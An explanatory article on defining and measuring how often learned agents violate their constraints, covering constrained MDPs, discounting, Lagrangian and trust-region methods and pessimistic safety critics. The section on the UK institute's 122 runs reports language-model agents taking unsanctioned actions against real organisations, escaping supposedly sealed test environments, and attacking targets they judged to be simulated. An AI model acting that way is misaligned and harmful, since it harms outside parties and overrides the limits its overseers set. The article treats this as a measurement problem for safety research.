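# Measuring how often deployed learned agents violate their constraints

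## What a constraint violation is and how its rate is defined

Reinforcement learning is a way of training software by trial and error. The software, called an agent, acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. In many tasks, there are also things the agent must not do. For example, a vehicle must not run into people, and a program working on somebody's computer must not open files it has no permission to open. A constraint is such a prohibition written in a form that a training procedure can use, and a violation is an occasion on which the agent breaks it. The violation rate is the number of violations divided by the amount of operation over which they were counted.

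"Violation rate" can refer to three different numbers. The first is the limit a designer sets before training on how much violation to allow. The second is the reported rate, calculated from the events that a detector (a sensor, a written rule, a human reviewer or another model) flags as violations once the agent is running. The third is the rate at which violations actually happen, which can be higher or lower than either of the others. For example, an agent trained to a limit of 1% may break its constraint 3% of the time while the reported rate is 0.5%, even if every calculation is correct.

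### A robot that must not hit people

For example, a wheeled robot might carry supplies along hospital corridors. Ten times a second, it reads its sensors and chooses a speed and direction. Each choice is one step. The state is everything that affects what happens next, mainly the positions and speeds of the robot and the people. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that the robot uses to choose an action based on what it observes. A policy can involve chance, so the robot may act differently on two visits to the same corner. The reward might be a point for each delivery, plus a smaller amount for getting closer to the right door.

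An episode is one run from start to end. Here it is a delivery attempt of 1,000 steps, which lasts a little under two minutes. A reset then returns the robot and its surroundings to a start state. In a simulator, a program that imitates the robot's physics and surroundings, a reset takes no effort and a collision hurts nobody. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei credit simulators with most of the field's successes. They also expected training for tasks involving people to move into the real world, because human behaviour is hard to simulate.

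The policy keeps changing during training, since each batch of experience alters the network. Developers then deploy one frozen version, perhaps with a filter that can veto its actions. Violations in the two phases should be counted separately. Ray and colleagues do this in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot-navigation tasks. They report the final policy's average cost per episode and, for the whole of training, the total cost divided by the total number of steps. The training figure mixes the behaviour of many successive policies, and they concede that a much longer run could "average away" badness early in training. It is therefore a poor guide to the final policy, which is what matters to a hospital buying the finished robot.

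### The constrained problem

One way to discourage collisions is to subtract a fixed penalty from the agent's reward for each one. But if the reward per trip is high enough, the agent may still collide often, as OpenAI explained in a blog post quoted by VentureBeat (2019). The alternative is to choose an acceptable collision rate first and then adjust the penalty until the agent meets it.

A penalty can work if its size is right. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated humanoid robot to squat without letting its body drop below a set height. An ordinary algorithm with a well-chosen penalty did about as well as their constrained method on both the task and safety. But the right penalty depended heavily on the task, and they saw no clear way to select it in advance. With a constraint, the designer states the quantity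 that matters and leaves the size of the penalty to the algorithm.

The standard formal statement is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. "Markov" means that the chances of the next state depend only on the present state and action. To the usual ingredients (states, actions, those chances, a reward, a distribution of starting states) a CMDP adds a cost function, which assigns a number c to each step, and a cost limit d. Writing π for the policy, the problem is to

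maximise J_R(π) = E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T] subject to J_C(π) = E[c₀ + c₁ + … + c_T] ≤ d.

E denotes the average over everything left to chance, namely where the episode starts, what the people in the corridor do, and which actions the policy draws. J_C is therefore the expected total cost of an episode. The simplest cost function, and the default in Safety Gym, is 1 for each step at which the robot is doing the forbidden thing and 0 otherwise. Ray and colleagues used episodes of 1,000 steps and a limit of 25 in their experiments, so a policy exactly at the limit is in violation on an average of one step in forty.

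The constraint in a CMDP applies to a policy's average cost, so no single episode can break it. A robot can hit someone in one episode and still have a policy that satisfies J_C ≤ d. As a result, the literature uses "constraint violation" both for the bad event itself and for the amount by which a policy's average cost exceeds the limit. Ray and colleagues use the second meaning for their constraint violation score. Averaged over their 18 constrained environments, one constrained method scored 0.026, on a scale where the same algorithm without constraints scores 1. Yet over the whole of training, it still took unsafe steps at about a quarter of the unconstrained agent's rate, so reading 0.026 as the frequency of accidents would be badly misleading. It is safer to keep the word "violation" for the event and to describe a policy whose average cost exceeds d as over its limit.

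### Four kinds of limit

A designer can bound more than the expected cost. *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues) lists four aims: never violating the constraint, limiting the expected cost, limiting the probability of a violation, and limiting the high-cost tail of the distribution. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) distinguishes seven formulations, which differ partly in whether the limit applies to an episode's total cost or to each step.

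A constraint that is "never" violated holds with probability one. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) covers problems in which this must be true even during training, and gives planetary exploration and healthcare as example applications. The hospital robot probably can't meet this standard if any contact counts as a violation, because a hurried nurse can walk into it while it is standing still.

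The CMDP above limits the mean cost. A limit on probability, called a joint chance constraint in control theory, requires that the chance of entering an unsafe state at any point in the episode stay at or below a figure such as 1%. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a variant for costs that accumulate, which limits the probability that the total exceeds a threshold. Value at risk instead fixes the probability and gives the corresponding cost. The 95% value at risk is the smallest total cost that at least 95% of episodes do not exceed.

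Value at risk does not measure how bad the remaining 5% of episodes are. Ray and colleagues define conditional value at risk (CVaR) as the mean cost over that worst fraction. Jiang and colleagues use the same name for the amount by which an episode's cost exceeds the limit, averaged over all episodes, including those that stay within the limit. This average is usually much smaller than the mean cost of the worst episodes.

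These measures can give very different results. In one example, a robot incurs a cost of 1 for every step it spends inside a forbidden zone around a person, and each episode lasts 1,000 steps. A steady robot has a cost of 25 in every episode. An erratic robot has a cost of 1,000 in 2.5% of episodes and 0 in the rest, so its average cost per episode is also 25.

| Measure | Steady robot | Erratic robot |
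|---|---|---|
| Mean cost per episode | 25 | 25 |
| Share of all steps in violation | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Episodes with at least one violation | 100% | 2.5% |
| Episodes with cost above 25 | 0% | 2.5% |
| 95% value at risk | 25 | 0 |
| 99% value at risk | 25 | 1,000 |
| Mean cost of the worst 5% of episodes | 25 | 500 |
| Expected excess over 25 | 0 | 24.4 |

Both robots meet a limit of 25 exactly, so a training procedure that uses only J_C does not favor either. The steady robot spends two and a half seconds of every trip too close to somebody. The erratic one stays out of the zone on 39 trips out of 40 and spends the whole of the fortieth inside it. The erratic robot is forty times better if any entry into the zone counts as an injury, but far worse if harm grows steeply with time spent there. Value at risk favors the erratic robot at the 95% level and the steady one at the 99% level. When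 each step has a cost of 0 or 1 and the mean is exactly 25, the share of episodes containing a violation can range from 2.5%, as with the erratic robot, to 100%, as with the steady one.

Optimisation alone can produce this kind of variability. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) contains a toy problem in which the agent can go left, earning one unit of reward and doing one unit of damage, or go right and finish. Under a limit of c on expected damage, the optimal policy goes left with probability c/(1 + c) each time. For c = 5, that probability is 5/6, so 17% of episodes have no damage, a third have more than 5 units, and about one in forty have 20 or more. Under a limit of 5 that must hold with probability one, the optimal policy goes left exactly five times and then stops. Both policies earn the same average reward. The paper concludes that a policy that is optimal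 for the expected-cost problem can still perform very poorly on safety when deployed.

A limit on the expected number of violating steps per episode also limits the probability that an episode contains a violation. Each episode with a violation adds at least one step to the count, so the probability is never greater than the expected number. Wachi and colleagues give this inequality as the usual way of approximating a chance constraint by something easier to train on. At d = 25 the inequality is useless, because a probability is never greater than 1 anyway. To use it to guarantee that at most 1% of episodes contain a violation, the designer has to bring the expected number of violating steps down to 0.01. This limit can be very strict. If a robot stays in violation for 200 steps whenever something goes wrong, it can go wrong in only one episode in 20,000. A low probability of violation also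 doesn't guarantee an equally low expected number, since a robot that violates in 1% of its episodes may average up to 10 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode.

Mestres and colleagues state that the two formulations are not equivalent, and their experiments show why people confuse them. They wanted to bound the probability of a violation per episode. Training directly on whether a violation occurred tended to stall, possibly because that signal is so sparse, so they trained with a limit on a summed cost that implies the bound. They then plotted the fraction of episodes with at least one violation. The limit and the reported rate were therefore in different units, connected by a theorem.

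### What discounting does to the count

Many algorithms apply a discount to future rewards and costs: they multiply whatever happens at step t by γᵗ, where γ is a number slightly below 1. This keeps an endless sum finite and tends to make learning more stable. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, for instance, write the constraint as

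J_C(π) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d.

With γ = 0.99, a violation at the first step has weight 1 and a violation at step 400 has weight 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or 0.018. Hitting a person forty seconds into the trip therefore counts about one fifty-sixth as much as hitting a person at the start. If the robot is in violation at every step from 400 to 999, those 600 unsafe steps have a discounted cost of about 1.8, less than that of two unsafe steps at the beginning.

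Discounting also changes the scale of the limit. When γ = 0.99, the discount weights sum to 100, so a discounted limit of 25 allows a policy to violate the constraint on a quarter of its steps, if the violations are spread evenly. Without discounting, the same limit over 1,000 steps allows violations on one step in forty. Readers therefore need to know which sum a cost limit refers to before they can convert it to a violation frequency.

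Mestres and colleagues calculate the price of discounting for a probability bound. They choose the cost so that, with no discount, a policy that meets the limit has a chance of at most δ of any violation in an episode. With a discount the guarantee loosens to δ multiplied by

κ = (1 − γⁿ) / (n(1 − γ)γⁿ⁻¹),

where n is the number of steps in the episode. Their humanoid's episodes last 500 steps. For γ = 0.999 the factor is 1.3, and a nominal 1% becomes 1.3%. For γ = 0.99 it is about 30, and the nominal 1% guarantees no more than 30%. This is the worst case, in which every violation comes at the very end of the episode. A designer can also undo the damage by dividing the permitted level by κ before training, at the price of a stricter constraint. They kept the discount in their own experiments because it led to better practical performance.

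### Event, exposure, tasks and policy

A rate is ordinarily a count of events divided by an amount of operation. For a learned agent, we must also specify which tasks it was doing and which policy it was running. Changing any of these can change the rate, even if the agent's skill stays the same.

What counts as a violation is partly a choice. For the humanoid's walking task, Mestres and colleagues treat the robot as safe while its base is at least 0.67 metres up, its tilt stays within set angles and its centre of pressure lies between its feet. Breaking any of these conditions is a violation, even if the robot doesn't fall over. The hospital would similarly have to choose whether to count collisions, touches or approaches within half a metre. It must also decide whether three seconds of continuous contact count as one violation or thirty, since the robot takes thirty steps in that time.

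Exposure can be measured in steps, episodes, hours, kilometres or encounters with people, and the same robot's violation rate can differ greatly depending on the unit. Suppose a robot has a probability of 0.0001 of a violation at each step, independent of the other steps. Over a 500-step episode, the chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰, or 4.9%. If violations instead came in unbroken bursts of about ten steps, the same share of unsafe steps would fall in only about 0.5% of episodes.

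The length of a step also varies between systems. The humanoid policy acts 50 times a second, while a policy that Mestres and colleagues trained for a small drone acts 100 times a second. Episodes last ten seconds in both cases, so the per-step probability of 0.0001 would mean at least one violation in 4.9% of episodes for the humanoid and 9.5% for the drone. Per hour of operation, it would mean an average of 18 violating steps for the humanoid, 36 for the drone, and 3.6 for the hospital robot, which takes ten steps a second. Hourly rates can mislead too, because an hour in an empty corridor at night adds to the denominator but offers hardly any opportunity to hit anyone. For a collision constraint, encounters with people may well be the least misleading unit, if they can be counted.

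The CMDP represents the distribution of tasks through the starting states and the behaviour of the surroundings. E averages over both, so the violation rate depends on the mix of tasks. Suppose the robot violates its constraint on 0.1% of deliveries to quiet wards and on 5% of deliveries to the emergency department. With nine quiet deliveries to every busy one, the overall rate is 0.59%. With equal numbers, it is 2.55%. The same effect occurs in Safety Gym, where the harder environments contain more objects to avoid and agents trained without constraints incur visibly higher costs.

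A usable violation rate describes one named version of the policy, together with its filter and settings. Research papers commonly report something broader. For example, Mestres and colleagues publish violation curves that follow policies through training in a simulator, averaged over five separate training runs that each produce a different network. These curves are useful for comparing algorithms, but they don't give the violation rate of the particular network that the researchers then loaded onto a real drone.

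### The UK institute's 122 runs

Violations are counted the same way for agents built on language models, whose actions are commands and messages instead of wheel speeds. In August 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body, disclosed that agents under test had acted against real people and organisations outside the test. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), staff had set agents a cybersecurity challenge in 122 runs, using seven models. The agents had access to the live internet, and the institute had switched off the classifiers, which are filters that developers normally use to block misuse. Its investigators found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs.

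Ten of the 122 runs, or 8.2%, contained at least one unsanctioned action. There were 19 such actions in total, an average of 0.16 per run. These rates correspond to the violation probability and the mean count in the robot example, and both are correct. They differ by a factor of 1.9 because the affected runs contained nearly two such actions on average. The institute describes the 19 cases as clustered in a few connected behaviours, arising mainly from one agent's single sustained line of activity. Counting lines of activity instead of actions would give an even smaller number.

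Both figures also pool models that behaved very differently. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 actions in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21% of runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for 2 actions in 1 of its 35 runs, or 3%. The other five models had no recorded cases in a combined 44 runs. The pooled 8.2% depends on how many runs the institute gave each model, so it is not the rate of any particular policy.

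Even the separate figures should not be applied to ordinary use. AISI notes that the tested models are not commercially available in that configuration. The tasks came from a single evaluation of one kind of challenge, which was designed to be hard. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the intended scope. The unit of exposure is a run at a cybersecurity exercise, which has no obvious equivalent in an office worker's use of a coding assistant. Calendar time is no better as a denominator, because Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test* dates the runs to 25–28 July, whereas AISI gives those dates for the unsanctioned behaviour.

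The measured rate also depends on how the evaluation was selected. The institute examined this one closely because an alarm had gone off during it, and a rate computed from the one batch that raised an alarm will tend to be higher than a rate over all comparable batches. The institute has since begun to audit earlier evaluations for similar behaviour that nobody noticed, and it writes that it cannot yet say how likely such behaviour is in other contexts.

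The choice of denominator can greatly change a violation rate. *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity evaluation runs and found three incidents in which a model had reached the open internet and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation. That is one in 47,000 runs, almost four thousand times lower than 8.2%. But the test environments were supposed to be sealed, and the agents got out through a misconfiguration. Since the event could not happen in a run with no way out, a better denominator would be the number of runs in which a way out existed. The two rates also count different events, since access to an organisation's systems is a narrower category than any unsanctioned action towards real people.

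Zero cases in 44 runs, divided among five models, are likewise weak evidence that any of them has a rate near zero. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, October 2026) reports experiments in simulated replications of the original evaluation. Mythos 5 again attacked frequently, often reasoning that its targets were part of the simulation. The problems were most prominent in that model, but models from other providers showed similar results.

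## How constrained training keeps violations down

Nobody knows in advance which policies keep their expected cost J_C within the limit d, so the agent has to run a policy during training to measure its cost. Lagrangian methods penalize cost and adjust the size of the penalty as measurements come in. Constrained policy optimization changes the policy in small steps so that its cost can't change much between measurements. Conservative Safety Critics uses both techniques and adds a network that predicts failures, which lets the agent reject a risky action before taking it.

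### An adjustable price on cost

The Lagrangian method replaces the constrained problem with a single objective:

J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d).

The Lagrange multiplier λ sets how much reward the agent loses for each unit of cost. At λ = 0, the agent ignores the constraint. At λ = 2, the hospital robot loses two points of reward for every step it spends in the forbidden zone around a person.

Training alternates between the policy and the price. The agent runs its current policy for a batch of episodes, which gives estimates of J_R and J_C. The algorithm then changes the policy's network slightly, in the direction that increases the objective at the current λ. Finally it updates the price:

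λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_C − d)),

where α is a small step size. The price goes up while the policy is over its limit and down while it is under. It can't fall below zero, because a negative price would reward violations. The updates stop changing λ only when J_C equals d, or when λ is already zero and the policy is under its limit anyway.

Suppose the limit is 25 unsafe steps per episode, the robot's early policy averages 125, and cutting through a crowd saves time worth two points per unsafe step. With α = 0.001, each update adds 0.1 to λ, so the penalty doesn't offset this gain until λ reaches 2, after 20 updates. If the robot runs 30 episodes between updates, it will have taken 75,000 unsafe steps over 600 episodes by then, compared with 15,000 for a policy at the limit.

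The cost then tends to fall too far. λ rises for as long as the cost is above 25, so it peaks just as the robot first meets the limit. The robot becomes too cautious and its cost drops well below 25. λ then slowly falls, and the robot drifts back over the limit. A larger α shortens the initial wait but tends to push λ further past the value needed to keep the cost at the limit.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that this is a familiar fault in control engineering. Because λ is a running total of past excesses, its update amounts to integral control, which oscillates when badly tuned. In one of their Safety Gym tasks, with a cost limit of 200, the cost and the multiplier swung up and down throughout training, a quarter of a cycle apart. Building on a 1988 analysis by Platt and Barr, they describe the policy's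 parameters x by the equation of an oscillator:

ẍ + Aẋ + αg∇g = 0.

Here g is the excess over the limit, and ∇g is the direction in which g grows fastest. The last term pulls the policy back towards the limit, like a spring, and the matrix A acts as friction. With too little friction, the policy swings back and forth across the limit.

Their remedy is to let λ depend on more than the running total:

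λ = max(0, K_P·(J_C − d) + K_I·I + K_D·∂).

I is the running total of the excess, ∂ is the increase in cost since the last update (or zero if the cost fell), and the three K's are constants the designer chooses. The K_P term raises the Lagrange multiplier as soon as the cost exceeds the limit and lowers it as soon as the cost comes down. In the oscillator equation, a term of this kind can only add to the friction. The K_D term reacts to a rising cost before the running total has built up. On the same Safety Gym task, this rule damped the oscillations and greatly reduced the violations.

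Even so, Lagrangian training guarantees little about the policies the agent runs before convergence. Proofs show that it converges to a policy within the constraint limit, but Stooke and colleagues note that these proofs require the penalty weight λ to change more slowly than the policy. The agent may therefore run many policies that exceed the limit before the penalty takes full effect.

### Small steps and a worst case

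In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) aimed to keep every policy during training near or below the limit. Their algorithm has to choose each new policy before anyone has run it, so it estimates that policy's cost from data collected with the current one.

The estimate uses the cost advantage A_C(s, a), which is the extra future cost the agent should expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy, compared with following that policy from the start. If a robot's usual behaviour at a corner leads to 3 expected unsafe steps and speeding up leads to 5, speeding up has a cost advantage of 2. The term "advantage" comes from the same calculation for rewards, where a high number is good. All these quantities are discounted by γ.

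At each update, the method looks for the new policy π with the highest estimated reward, subject to two conditions:

J_C(π_k) + E[A_C(s, a)]/(1 − γ) ≤ d,

average KL divergence between π and π_k ≤ δ.

In the first condition, π_k is the current policy, and the average is over states from π_k and actions from the new policy. The second condition defines the trust region, the set of policies close enough to the current one for the estimate to be reliable. KL divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they are identical. With δ = 0.01, for example, a policy that turns left or right with equal probability can move to about 57% left and 43% right.

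The estimate is exact for a policy that hasn't changed. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) adds that its slope is also correct at that point, so the estimate is good for very small changes. It becomes inaccurate for larger changes because a new policy leads the agent into new states. For example, a robot that starts to keep close to the left wall will meet people coming out of doors it used to pass at a distance, and the old policy's records contain few such meetings.

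Achiam and colleagues prove a limit on this error. If an update satisfies both conditions exactly, the new policy's cost satisfies

J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ)·γ·ε_C/(1 − γ)².

ε_C is the absolute value of the average cost advantage of the new policy's actions, in the state where that value is largest. The excess over d doesn't accumulate across updates, because each update starts again from the cost of the current policy.

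The guarantee is weak at ordinary settings. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the permitted excess is 1,400 times ε_C. When each step costs 0 or 1, a policy's discounted cost can't exceed 100, so with d = 25 the bound excludes some possible costs only if ε_C is below about 0.054. That is hard to achieve because ε_C depends on the worst state, while the trust region limits only the average change. If the new policy's behaviour at a single blind corner adds one expected unsafe step, ε_C is at least 1 and the bound permits an excess of at least 1,400, however rarely the robot goes there.

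A stricter update would keep the policy within its limit every time by adding the worst-case error to the estimated cost before comparing the result with d. Achiam and colleagues don't use it because its steps would be too small when γ is close to 1. For example, if the current policy were one unit under its limit and ε_C were only 0.01, the average KL divergence would have to stay below about 0.00005, or one two-hundredth of the trust region above. Their practical method gives up the strict guarantee so that the agent can learn at a reasonable speed.

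Computing the practical update introduces more error because the algorithm treats the reward and cost as linear near the current policy and estimates everything from a finite batch of episodes. If the policy exceeds its cost limit and no nearby policy would meet it, the algorithm takes a recovery step meant only to reduce cost. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024), which uses the same kind of update for a stricter constraint, warns that approximation errors can make even a recovery step violate the constraint. Its algorithm therefore shortens a proposed step until the constraint appears to hold.

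Constrained policy optimization has a stronger theoretical basis than simple Lagrangian algorithms, but the Lagrangian algorithms did as well or better in the Safety Gym experiments of Ray and colleagues, according to Stooke and colleagues.

### Predicting failure before acting

Both methods so far learn from the cost of whole batches of episodes, and neither stops the agent from taking a particular dangerous action. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) adds a check on individual actions. Its cost signal is 1 when a catastrophic failure happens and 0 otherwise. A failure ends the episode, so each episode has at most one, and the expected cost equals the probability of failure. The limit on this probability is χ.

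The agent starts without knowing which states are dangerous and has no safe controller to fall back on. It learns what counts as a failure by failing, so it cannot avoid failures entirely when all its data come from its own attempts.

The safety critic is a network Q_C(s, a) that estimates the probability of a later failure if the agent takes action a in state s. The algorithm stores every step the agent takes and trains the critic on these records. If a step led to failure, the critic's target is 1. Otherwise the target is γ times the critic's estimate for the next state and action, so a failure also raises the estimates for the steps before it.

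Trained in this way alone, the critic might be too optimistic about actions that the agent has hardly tried. Bharadhwaj and colleagues therefore minimise

½·E[(Q_C − target)²] + α·(E_recorded[Q_C] − E_policy[Q_C]).

Here α is the weight on the second term, not the step size for λ. E_recorded is the critic's average over the actions in the records, and E_policy is its average over the actions that the current policy would choose in the same states. Minimising the second term raises the estimates for actions the current policy would choose and lowers them for recorded actions. If the hospital robot becomes more likely to squeeze between a bed and a wall, which it has never done before, the second term raises the estimated risk of doing so, and the records contain no successes to lower it. The idea comes from conservative Q-learning, a method for learning from fixed records, which uses the opposite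 sign to keep reward estimates low.

While collecting data, the agent draws an action from its policy and takes it if the critic's prediction, Q_C, is at or below a threshold ε. If not, it draws again, up to 100 times. If none of the 100 passes, it takes the one with the lowest Q_C. One passage of the paper describes a different rule, in which the agent always draws 100 actions and picks the one with the lowest Q_C among those that pass. The threshold would make no difference under that rule, because the agent would take the action with the lowest Q_C whether or not any passed.

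The threshold depends on how often the agent has been failing:

ε = (1 − γ)(χ − V̂_C),

where V̂_C is the measured failure rate in the previous round of training. With γ = 0.99, χ = 0.03 and no recent failures, ε is 0.0003. An action passes only if a critic designed to exaggerate puts its risk of failure at 0.03% or less. If the agent has been failing in more than 3% of episodes, ε is negative, and no action can pass as long as the critic's outputs are valid probabilities. An agent that is failing often thus relies entirely on the fallback, at the time when it most needs the filter.

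The policy update has the same form as in constrained policy optimization. The algorithm looks for the highest estimated reward within a trust region of size δ, subject to

V_C(π_old) + E[Â_C(s, a)]/(1 − γ) ≤ χ.

V_C(π_old) is the failure probability of the old policy, and Â_C is the cost advantage computed from the overestimating critic. The algorithm handles this constraint with a Lagrange multiplier that it adjusts during training. It then shortens the step until the KL divergence is within δ, and keeps the old policy if 20 attempts fail.

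### What Theorem 1 guarantees

The main theorem of Bharadhwaj and colleagues says that, with probability at least 1 − ω, each new policy has a failure probability of at most

χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ)·γ·ε_C/(1 − γ)².

The last term is the worst-case excess from constrained policy optimization. The term with Δ is the credit for using a pessimistic critic.

| Symbol | Meaning | Can the designer know it? |
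|---|---|---|
| χ | Limit on the probability of failure per episode | Yes, by choosing it |
| ω | Chance that the bound does not hold | Yes, by choosing it |
| γ | Discount factor | Yes, by choosing it |
| δ | Size of the trust region | Yes, by choosing it |
| ζ | Error in the measured failure rate of the old policy | Only within statistical limits |
| Δ | Average amount by which the critic overstates the cost advantage | Only by comparison with true values |
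| ε_C | Largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any state, ignoring sign | No, except in very small problems |

The sampling error ζ is the easiest unknown quantity to deal with, because running more episodes makes it smaller. It can still be large compared with the limit. If a policy fails in 3% of episodes, the rate measured over 100 episodes has a standard error of 1.7 percentage points.

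Estimating Δ requires the true failure probabilities. In a simulator, a researcher could approximate them by starting many episodes from the same state, but this is impractical with a physical robot. Finding ε_C would require searching every state, including those the agent has never visited. Its value also depends on the new policy, and Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can calculate it exactly before the update.

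The paper's own settings are γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01. Suppose ε_C is 0.01, so that in no state does the new policy change the expected risk by more than one percentage point. The last term is then

√0.02 × 0.99 × 0.01/0.0001 = 14.0.

With χ = 0.03 and no sampling error, the theorem's upper bound on the probability of failure is 14.03 before any reduction due to the critic. This bound is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

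The credit is 100 times Δ. If the critic overstates the cost advantage by 0.10 on average, the bound is 4.03, which is still useless because it is above 1. At Δ = 0.14 the bound is 0.03, the limit the designer wanted. At Δ = 0.15 it is −0.97. A probability can't be negative, so the theorem's assumptions can't all be true in that case. The bound lies between 0 and 1 only if Δ is between about 0.130 and 0.140. To use the theorem, a designer would have to know the critic's average error to within a hundredth and would also need a value for ε_C.

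Bharadhwaj and colleagues argue that a suitable choice of α makes Δ large enough to cancel the last term. Since they can't calculate ε_C, they replace it with the largest value they think it could have, which is 2. The last term then becomes 2,800, and to cancel it they require

Δ > 2√(2δ)·γ/(1 − γ) + (1 − γ)ζ.

At the paper's settings, the right-hand side of the condition is at least 28. The paper also caps Q_C at 1. If the estimated and true failure probabilities both lie between 0 and 1, each advantage lies between −1 and 1, so Δ can't be more than 2 and the condition can't be met. Shrinking the trust region would help, but δ would have to fall below about 0.00005, roughly 1/200 of the value used.

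Their formula for α has the same problem. It divides the required overestimate by a measure of how much the policy changed in the previous update. For a change as large as the trust region allows, such as the move from 50–50 to 57–43, this measure is about 0.02, so α would have to be at least roughly 1,400. They used 0.5. They found nearly the same performance with 0.05 and 5, so the weight that is supposed to secure the guarantee seems to have had little effect in practice.

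They discuss one obstacle to a very large α. If the critic overestimates risk enough, no action passes the filter and the agent stops moving. They therefore limit the number of draws to 100, and they say that because of this limit the guarantee fails early in training, while the critic is still inaccurate. They cite their experiments as evidence that it holds for most of training. The experiments can show only that the measured failure rate was below χ, which could be true whether or not the theorem applied.

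Another mismatch is that Bharadhwaj and colleagues define V_C as an undiscounted sum, which makes it a probability, but their proof uses inequalities that hold for discounted sums. A policy that failed at step 400 of every episode would have a discounted cost of only 0.018, so it would satisfy a discounted limit of 0.03. The theorem as proved would not exclude this policy, but the actual algorithm would detect it by counting failures without a discount when it measures V̂_C.

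The theorem is still a useful design guide because it correctly suggests that smaller policy changes, more episodes per update and a more pessimistic critic should all make training safer. But it gives no meaningful numerical bound on the probability of failure at these settings. Neither does a companion theorem about total failures over a whole training run, whose proof assumes that the terms cancel.

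### The failures in the experiments

Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks. In two, a point-shaped agent or a car had to reach a goal while avoiding traps. The agent started with 25 units of health, lost one for each step in a trap, and died at zero. In two others, a robot arm pushed a block across a table and failed if the block toppled or left a marked area. In the last, a four-legged robot had to walk without falling. That task was so hard that every method began from a controller that could already stand.

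They compared their method with four others: constrained policy optimization; an ordinary unconstrained algorithm; the same algorithm with a fixed penalty of 10 per failure; and a method with 20 ordinary safety critics in place of one pessimistic critic. Episodes lasted 500 steps, and each result came from four training runs with different random seeds. The caption for the main comparison lists χ as 0.03, but the caption for the fuller version in the appendix lists it as 0.05.

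The pessimistic critic had fewer failures during training than all the other methods, with rates up to 50% lower than those of earlier safe-exploration methods. It collected about as much reward or more. The results appear as curves rather than tables, so the typical reduction is hard to work out. Constrained policy optimization and the 20-critic method also got close to zero failures per episode in the end, so the pessimistic critic's main advantage was getting there sooner. That matters a great deal if the agent is learning on a physical robot, but much less to someone who will only use the finished policy.

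They also varied the failure limit, χ. Stricter limits led to fewer failures and slower learning, consistent with the theory. But there were "quite a few failures" even at χ = 0, which they blame mostly on the critic's errors early in training. The failure rate usually fell below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes, or up to 250,000 steps, so the limit doesn't show how often the agent failed before then.

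A little prior knowledge shortened this dangerous period, because the agents didn't have to collect every example of danger themselves. In the car task, the researchers gave each method 1,000 recorded steps, labelled by whether the car was in a trap. All the methods then had fewer failures, and the pessimistic critic benefited the most.

### When the critic underestimates the cost

A pessimistic critic guards against underestimating cost, an error that later work measured directly. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* that ordinary cost critics systematically make this error, and that it is a major reason agents exceed their limits during training.

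The bias arises even if the critic's errors are zero on average. Suppose two actions both have a true future cost of 10, and the critic independently estimates each at either 8 or 12 with equal probability. An agent trying to reduce its cost picks the action with the lower estimate. That estimate is 8 in three cases out of four, so it averages 9, although the true cost of the chosen action is always 10. With ten such actions to choose from, the lowest estimate is almost always 8. The critic then uses these low estimates as targets for earlier states, which spreads the error. As a result, a dangerous route with a high reward can appear to be within the limit.

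To check this, Gao and colleagues trained agents with constrained policy optimization and with the improved Lagrangian method of Stooke and colleagues. At intervals, they compared the critic's estimates with the average discounted cost of 1,000 episodes under the same policy. The estimates were well below the true values for both methods in every environment they show. This affects the guarantees discussed above, because an update that satisfies its constraint under a biased critic's estimates may still violate it in reality.

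Their own method, MICE, gives the agent a memory of places where things went wrong. The name stands for Memory-driven Intrinsic Cost Estimation. The memory stores the states with a positive cost that the previous policy visited, in a compressed form that roughly preserves the distances between them. For each new state, the algorithm finds the ten nearest states in the memory and gives each one a similarity score of

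0.001/(distance² + 0.001).

An identical state scores 1, and a state at a distance of 0.1 scores 0.09. The intrinsic cost is the square root of the summed scores, after rescaling. When training the critic, the algorithm multiplies the intrinsic cost by a factor β and adds the result to the real cost. It raises β when the critic's estimates are below the costs observed in recent episodes, and lowers β when they are above.

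A conservative safety critic raises the estimated risk of actions that the records don't contain, while MICE raises the estimated risk of states that resemble known dangerous ones. If the hospital robot has had several near-collisions outside the emergency department, MICE raises the estimated risk for that whole area, but it makes no such adjustment for a corridor that the robot has never visited.

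Gao and colleagues tested MICE on four Safety Gym navigation tasks and four tasks in which a simulated robot runs in a straight line under a speed limit. Each training run lasted ten million steps, with episodes of up to 1,000 steps, a cost limit of 25 and six random seeds per method. MICE exceeded the cost limit less than the methods it was compared with and earned similar or higher reward. Its critic's estimates had close to zero error, while the other methods' estimates were clearly too low. In some tasks the older methods earned more reward, but only while exceeding the cost limit.

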